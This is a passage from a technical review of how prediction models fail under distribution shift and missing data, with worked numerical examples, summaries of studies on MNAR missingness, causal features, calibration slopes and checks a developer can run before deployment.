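The weight on $X_1$ falls from 3 to 0 and the risk rises from 1 to 10.

An analyst could have caught this error before deployment by comparing the matrix calculated from source data with the one measured in the target. If only the masking differs, the two should agree apart from sampling error. Here the source calculation gives −3 for the average product of the two features, but the target value is 0. Averaging the two estimates, as the algorithm does, would hide the disagreement. The comparison needs no target outcomes, but without them it cannot detect a change in how the features affect the outcome.

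### Gaps that depend on hidden values

Statisticians call a value missing not at random when its absence depends on something the analyst cannot see. *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* extends the problem to this case, assuming that the records mark missing values as missing.

Suppose that a clinic in the numerical case records $X_1$ only when it is above average. A missing $X_1$ is then below average. For a patient with a proxy value of 0, this lowers the expected value of $X_1$ from the usual estimate of 0 to about −0.25. Filling in 0 gives a risk of 1.9 for these patients, whereas filling in −0.25 gives 1.33.

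If the source had no missing values and the same kind of patients as the clinic, an analyst could work out which values are missing at the clinic by comparing its visible values with the source's. In practice, both places usually have gaps. The proposed procedure therefore imputes missing values separately in source and target, with a method designed for such gaps, and then reweights the source patients to resemble the target's. It can handle changes in both the patients and the gaps. Whether it works depends on whether the imputation can recover the distribution of the missing values in both places, which requires assumptions about why they are missing.

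The researchers apply the procedure to eICU hospitals in two regions of the United States. Across 57 features, on average, nearly 18% of values were missing in the South and about 13% in the Northeast. These averages understate the difference, because more than 30 features had no missing values in the Northeast, compared with fewer than five in the South. A model fitted in the Northeast could therefore rely on many features that are always present there but sometimes missing in the South. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference in missing data to different policies and procedures.

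### Groups that are missing from the source

Sometimes the source lacks a whole group of cases instead of a feature. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bird photographs where the source has landbirds on land and on water, and waterbirds on land, but no waterbirds on water. A model fitted to this source would learn that a water background always means a landbird.

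Ying and colleagues assume that each kind of photograph looks the same in the source and the target, and that only the proportions differ. The group missing from the source then shows up in the target as a surplus. Suppose 10% of the source's landbirds on water have a certain appearance and the target has 600 landbirds on water. About 60 of these should have that appearance. If 240 of the target's water photographs have it, the other 180 must be waterbirds, so such a photograph has a 75% probability of showing a waterbird.

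The analyst does not know that the target has 600 landbirds on water. Ying and colleagues estimate each group's proportion by finding the mixture of known groups that best matches the unlabelled target data. They report higher accuracy on simulated and real data than methods that ignore the missing group.

As with the hospital's vaccination records, the calculation attributes every unexplained difference to one cause. If landbirds looked different in the target photographs, the calculation would count some of them as waterbirds.

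### Avoiding features that often go missing

Developers can also try to build a model that rarely needs a missing value in the first place. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{prediction error}+\alpha\,\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of cases in which the model has to use a missing feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

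Decision trees suit this approach because they can use different features for different patients. In one example, an ordinary tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment begins with a brain scan that 77% of patients never had. A tree fitted with the penalty begins with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had one. It never requires a value that is missing, and its AUC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree. A linear model uses the same features for everyone. Its penalty on each weight grows with how often that feature is missing, so the model tends to drop features that are often missing.

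On data from patients with suspected dementia, the method changed the models as follows:

| Model | AUC, ordinary | AUC, with penalty | Cases needing a missing value, ordinary | Cases needing a missing value, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.720 | 0.684 | 64% | 12% |
| Single tree | 0.727 | 0.741 | 12% | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.750 | 0.780 | 66% | 3% |

The linear model lost some accuracy, while the tree-based models lost none. The researchers considered only penalties that kept at least 95% of the best AUC and chose the one whose model relied least on missing values, so they accepted small losses by design.

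The method works only if missing values follow a pattern that the model can learn. If a feature goes missing completely at random, any model that always uses it will encounter missing values at the same rate. The method also assumes that the pattern stays the same after training, and Stempfle and colleagues leave robustness to shifts for future work. In Confounded Features, the source records are complete, so the penalty is zero whatever weights the model uses. The method would leave the weights at 3 and 1, and the predictor would fail as before once $X_1$ disappeared. Developers who expect missing values could base the penalty on the missingness rates at deployment, but they would need to know those rates beforehand.

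### Prediction intervals

Even when a model has the right weights, its uncertainty estimates can be wrong after a change in missingness. Suppose that half of the target records lack $X_1$, and that missingness flags allow the best possible prediction with or without it. The error variance is 1 when $X_1$ is visible and 1.9 when it is missing. An interval of ±1.98 around each prediction would contain the outcome 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when $X_1$ is visible and 85% when it is missing.

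*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, reports a similar gap in intensive-care data. Conformal prediction sets interval widths from a model's errors on past cases. The standard version covered 90% of patients overall but only 82% of a group with few missing values. In the two-feature example, coverage is lower for the patients with missing values. The reverse could happen in intensive care if doctors order more tests for patients whose condition is harder to predict. Setting the width separately for each missingness group removes the error from pooling unlike groups, but it leaves fewer past cases for each group and does not correct for a shift within a group.

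## How often real shifts take this form

Most of the experiments so far used artificial masking, invented outcomes or both. Zhou and colleagues' two hospitals provided real outcomes and real missing data, but the hospitals differed in too many ways to attribute the failures there to confounding alone. Larger surveys of real shifts measure how much accuracy models lose in a new place. The surveys below show whether proxies stay useful after a shift and how often the rule that connects features to outcomes changes, but they do not count how often losing a feature makes a model worse than the mean.

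### Proxies usually help

Common advice is to use only features that cause the outcome, because causal relationships should hold in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this advice in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 yes/no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a natural division into source and target. In the diabetes task, for example, the source and target contain people of different races.

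The features were sorted by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, only four met this standard: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely.

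In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature had the best accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. After the shift, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than that of the models with all features in seven tasks, and less in only one, the prediction of hospital deaths. In that task the causal model gave everyone the more common outcome, as causal models essentially did in seven of the 16 tasks.

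In all five tasks that had features resulting from the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

On the strongest reading of these results, real proxies usually help after a shift, so developers who discard them as a precaution will lose accuracy. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. For reasons Nastl and Hardt could not explain, models for this task did better in the target domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, although that feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

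Their results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' example, because every feature stayed available in the target. The full two-feature predictor also does well as long as it receives both features, even if the link changes.

The causal labels were also judgements, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict standard may have excluded real causes. The theory recommends using all the direct causes of the outcome, and using only some of them can be worse than using none, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose that $b=3$, $c=1$ and the link is 3, and that an analyst keeps $X_1$ but rejects $X_2$ as a proxy. The best weight on $X_1$ is then its total effect, 6. If the link changes to −3, the total effect becomes zero, and the analyst's predictor has a risk of 38, compared with an outcome variance of 2. The predictor with both features still has a risk of 1.

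Finally, accuracy can hide overshoot. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group a 99% risk when the true rate is 60%. Its yes/no predictions are right 60% of the time, the same as if it had given everyone a 60% risk. But its mean squared error is 0.39, which is 1.6 times the outcome variance of 0.24.

### Replies and later tests

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for Nastl and Hardt's result. They argue that real datasets often leave out a common cause of the features and the outcome, and that the distribution of this hidden cause differs between places. Features that don't affect the outcome can then improve predictions because they contain information about the hidden cause.

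In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every place but fell with it in a regression on the pooled data. Adding summary statistics of the feature for each place, such as its mean and spread, recovered the right direction. Adding a second feature related to the hidden cause reduced the error further.

This explanation holds only if the link between the extra feature and the hidden cause is stable. Reddy and colleagues assume that only the distribution of the hidden cause changes, and that other variables depend on it in the same way as before. If the link changes, the extra feature can make predictions worse, as in the two-feature example when the link reverses.

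Additional features do not always help. *CAFE* (2026) uses US census data from different states and years to compare programs that build new features from existing ones. In two of three shifts, models did worse in the target with features from a program that relies on correlations than with only the original features. The new features were calculated from the original ones, so they added no information to offset misleading patterns.

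### How often the rule itself changes

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation for their result. If source and target differ only by a covariate shift, a flexible model with all the features will come close to the best predictor in both. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how often such an assumption fails.

They used three US census datasets, on income, moving house and public health insurance, and two traffic datasets, on road accidents and taxi journeys. For each pair of source and target, they split a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different features and a part due to a different rule by comparing the rules on the kinds of cases that both places share.

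Among 169 pairs with a loss of more than eight percentage points, the changed rule accounted for over half of the loss in 87% and for over 60% of it in 70%. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs in which the rule was the main reason at 80%.) They chose these seven cases to show a wide range:

| Outcome | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
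| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi journey | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

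The researchers constructed the last case by sampling different proportions of each age group. The others are natural shifts.

The 87% applies only to pairs with a large loss of accuracy, so it does not mean the rule changes in most moves to a new place. In several older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, models fitted on the largest group predicted outcomes in the smallest group almost as well as models fitted on the smallest group itself. This may partly explain why Nastl and Hardt found that using all the features was so dependable.

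Liu and colleagues suspect that the rule changes so often because tables leave out important features. In the income data, they found that the rules for California and Puerto Rico differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. These jobs require a lot of communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census. With this feature, the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

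The two-feature example predicts this result when an omitted cause becomes available, because a change in the rule then becomes a change in the features, which a model can handle. The new feature barely raised accuracy in California, from 81.4% to 81.5%, so an analyst with only Californian data would have had almost no reason to collect it. It also did not help everywhere, and a move from California to South Dakota showed no significant improvement.

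The experiment also does not prove that language caused the difference, because English proficiency may be related to other differences between the two economies. And a model that relies on the new feature will have a new weakness if a later user doesn't record that feature.

### Features measured differently

A feature can also stay in the records but change its meaning, for instance when a hospital buys a new instrument or replaces its software. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting hospital deaths across a change of clinical information system as a task where causal methods might do better than they did in the 16 tasks.

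Medical researchers usually judge a model in a new setting by its calibration and its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. One measure of calibration is the slope from a regression of the outcome on the prediction. A slope of 1 means differences between predictions are the right size on average.

For any predictor $f$ with calibration slope $s$, the risk is

$$r(f)=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(1-2s)\operatorname{Var}(f)+\big(E[f]-E[Y]\big)^2.$$

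A model whose average prediction is correct therefore does worse than guessing the mean exactly when its slope is below one half. In the masked two-feature example, this slope is the ratio $s$ used earlier to distinguish overshoot from reversal.

Overshoot therefore produces a slope between zero and one half, while reversal produces a negative slope and discrimination worse than chance. If discrimination falls but the slope stays near 1, the model has lost information but still does at least as well as the mean.

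The table shows these measures for the full predictor with $b=3$ and $c=1$. The link is −3 except in the last row, where it is −1.

| Change in the recorded $X_1$ | Average prediction minus average outcome | Calibration slope | Pairs in the right order | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Every reading 0.5 too high | 1.5 | 1 | 75% | −0.63 |
| Every reading multiplied by 1.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 63% | −0.63 |
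| Random error with variance 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 | 63% | −0.63 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0.10 | 57% | −4.00 |
| Always zero, link of −1 | 0 | −0.50 | 41% | −0.67 |

The second, third and fourth rows have the same risk, 3.25, but need different corrections. If every reading is too high by the same amount, subtracting 1.5 from each prediction restores the original accuracy. Multiplied readings affect the slope and the ranking in the same way as random error. An analyst who knows the factor can divide by it, but nobody can remove random error from a single reading.

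Even a small random error can make the predictor do worse than the mean. At a link of −3, this happens once the variance of the error exceeds one ninth of the variance of $X_1$. As with masking, the cancellation between the two features fails, but only partly.

Overfitting can also lower the calibration slope, so an analyst should compare the slope in the new setting with the slope on held-out source data. For yes/no outcomes, researchers usually calculate the slope from the log odds. The threshold of one half is then only approximate, but a negative slope still indicates reversal.

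### Controlled tests of a mismatch

Two experiments from 2026 changed only the missing values. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between models on 64 datasets in which each case is a time series. They trained three classifiers on complete series, then removed between 5% and 30% of the values from the validation and test data, either at scattered points or in one continuous block. They filled the gaps by linear interpolation.

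They chose the classifier that did best on the validation data and measured its accuracy on the test data. When the validation data had the wrong type of missingness, average test accuracy fell by 1.14 percentage points. Accuracy fell in 49 datasets, rose in seven and did not change in eight. With 5% of the values missing, the wrong type made no measurable difference, but with 30% missing it lowered accuracy by 2.46 points.

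Nearly all of the loss occurred when the test data had scattered gaps. One classifier was usually the best on such data, and the researchers chose it less often when the validation data had blocks missing. The type of gap had a much larger direct effect on accuracy. Even the best of the three classifiers averaged 11.1 points lower on test series with blocks missing than on those with scattered gaps.

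In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) tested graph neural networks, which classify an item using its own features and those of the items connected to it. They removed half of the feature values from the training data, in patterns that depended on the values themselves or on the correct class. In the test data, 50%, 25% or none of the values were missing, at random. They scored ten methods by F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

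Some methods did worse when the test data were more complete. On data from electrical sensors, PCFI, which fills gaps from connected items, scored 0.82 when half of the values were missing in the same pattern in training and testing. It scored 0.69 on complete test data.

The largest drop was on medical data. GSPN, a method that models the distribution of the features, scored 0.62 when half of the test values were missing at random, but 0.26 when none were. Four other methods all scored 0.241 on these data when 99% of the values were missing, which is probably the score for giving every patient the same diagnosis. GSPN was therefore hardly better than a constant guess on complete records, although it scored 0.65 on them when it was also trained on complete records.

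Such drops were not typical. Ferrini and colleagues write that most models did worse with 25% of values missing at random than with 50% missing in the training pattern, but for the five methods they highlight, their figures for three of the datasets show a fall in only six or seven of 15 comparisons. Many methods improved a great deal on complete data. A simple network with missingness indicators improved its score from 0.84 to 0.92 on the sensor data where PCFI's fell.

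The same network was less stable on the medical data when the training gaps depended on the diagnosis. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 when the same share of test values was missing at random. The score of FP, a method that fills the gaps from connected patients without using indicators, rose from 0.80 to 0.82. Rockenschaub and colleagues found a similar but stronger effect when gaps depended on the outcome.

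Neither experiment measured squared error, so they can't show how often overshoot occurred.

### Checks before deployment

A developer can test for the failure in Zhou and colleagues' example without data from the target distribution. The developer replaces one feature in held-out source data with the value the production system will use when that feature is missing, then runs the model without refitting it. If the squared error exceeds the outcome variance in the same data, the model does worse without that feature than predicting the mean would. Refitting the model without the feature then shows how much of the error is avoidable.

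In the numerical case with a link of −3, the results would be:

| Masked feature | Error of the existing model | Error after refitting | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $X_1$ | 10 | 1.9 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Masking both features is harmless by comparison because the model then predicts the mean. Masking several features can also do more harm than masking one. Suppose the records contain four copies of $X_1$ and the model gives each a weight of 0.75. Masking any one copy raises the error only to 1.56, which is below the outcome variance, but masking all four raises it to 10. Developers should therefore also mask together any features that are likely to disappear together, such as all the results from one laboratory.

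A developer can find out which proxy is responsible by comparing each proxy's weight in linear models fitted with and without the suspected cause. If there are only two features, this comparison is enough to tell whether the model will do worse than guessing the mean. With more features, the errors from several proxies can add up or cancel, so the masked error is a better measure of their combined effect. The masked error also works for models that don't have a single weight per feature.

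When several models are available and more than a few per cent of the values will be missing in deployment, Zhao and colleagues recommend validating the models on data with the same pattern of missing values. If that pattern is uncertain, they suggest comparing the models under several patterns.

Once the model is in use, some failures show up in its predictions before any outcomes are known. If the predictions' standard deviation is more than twice the outcome's, the model does worse than guessing the mean, however well the two are correlated. Under pure masking, the outcome's standard deviation is the same as in the source, so it can be estimated from source data. In the numerical case, the predictions have a standard deviation of 3.16 and the outcome 1.41, so this check would catch the error. It would miss the reversal at a link of −1, where the predictions vary less than the outcome.

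These checks cover only the differences between source and target that the developer has thought of. Masking source data cannot show what happens when the link changes, because those data contain the old link. The proxy-only predictor from the earlier example would pass every masking test and still have 17 times the error of guessing the mean after the link reversed. Random masking also does not reproduce gaps that depend on a patient's condition, although a developer who suspects such a pattern can imitate it. If the source already has unmarked gaps, the held-out data have them too, so the test will not show how the model performs on complete records.

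The checks cannot reveal a missing cause like English proficiency either. To detect one, a developer needs a small sample of outcomes from the target. With 100 outcomes in the numerical case, the estimated calibration slope would be about 0.10, give or take 0.09, which is clearly below one half. Liu and colleagues also found small target samples useful for improving a model. Adding 250 cases from Puerto Rico to the training data raised accuracy there more when the cases came from the group where the two rules differed most than when they came from the whole population.
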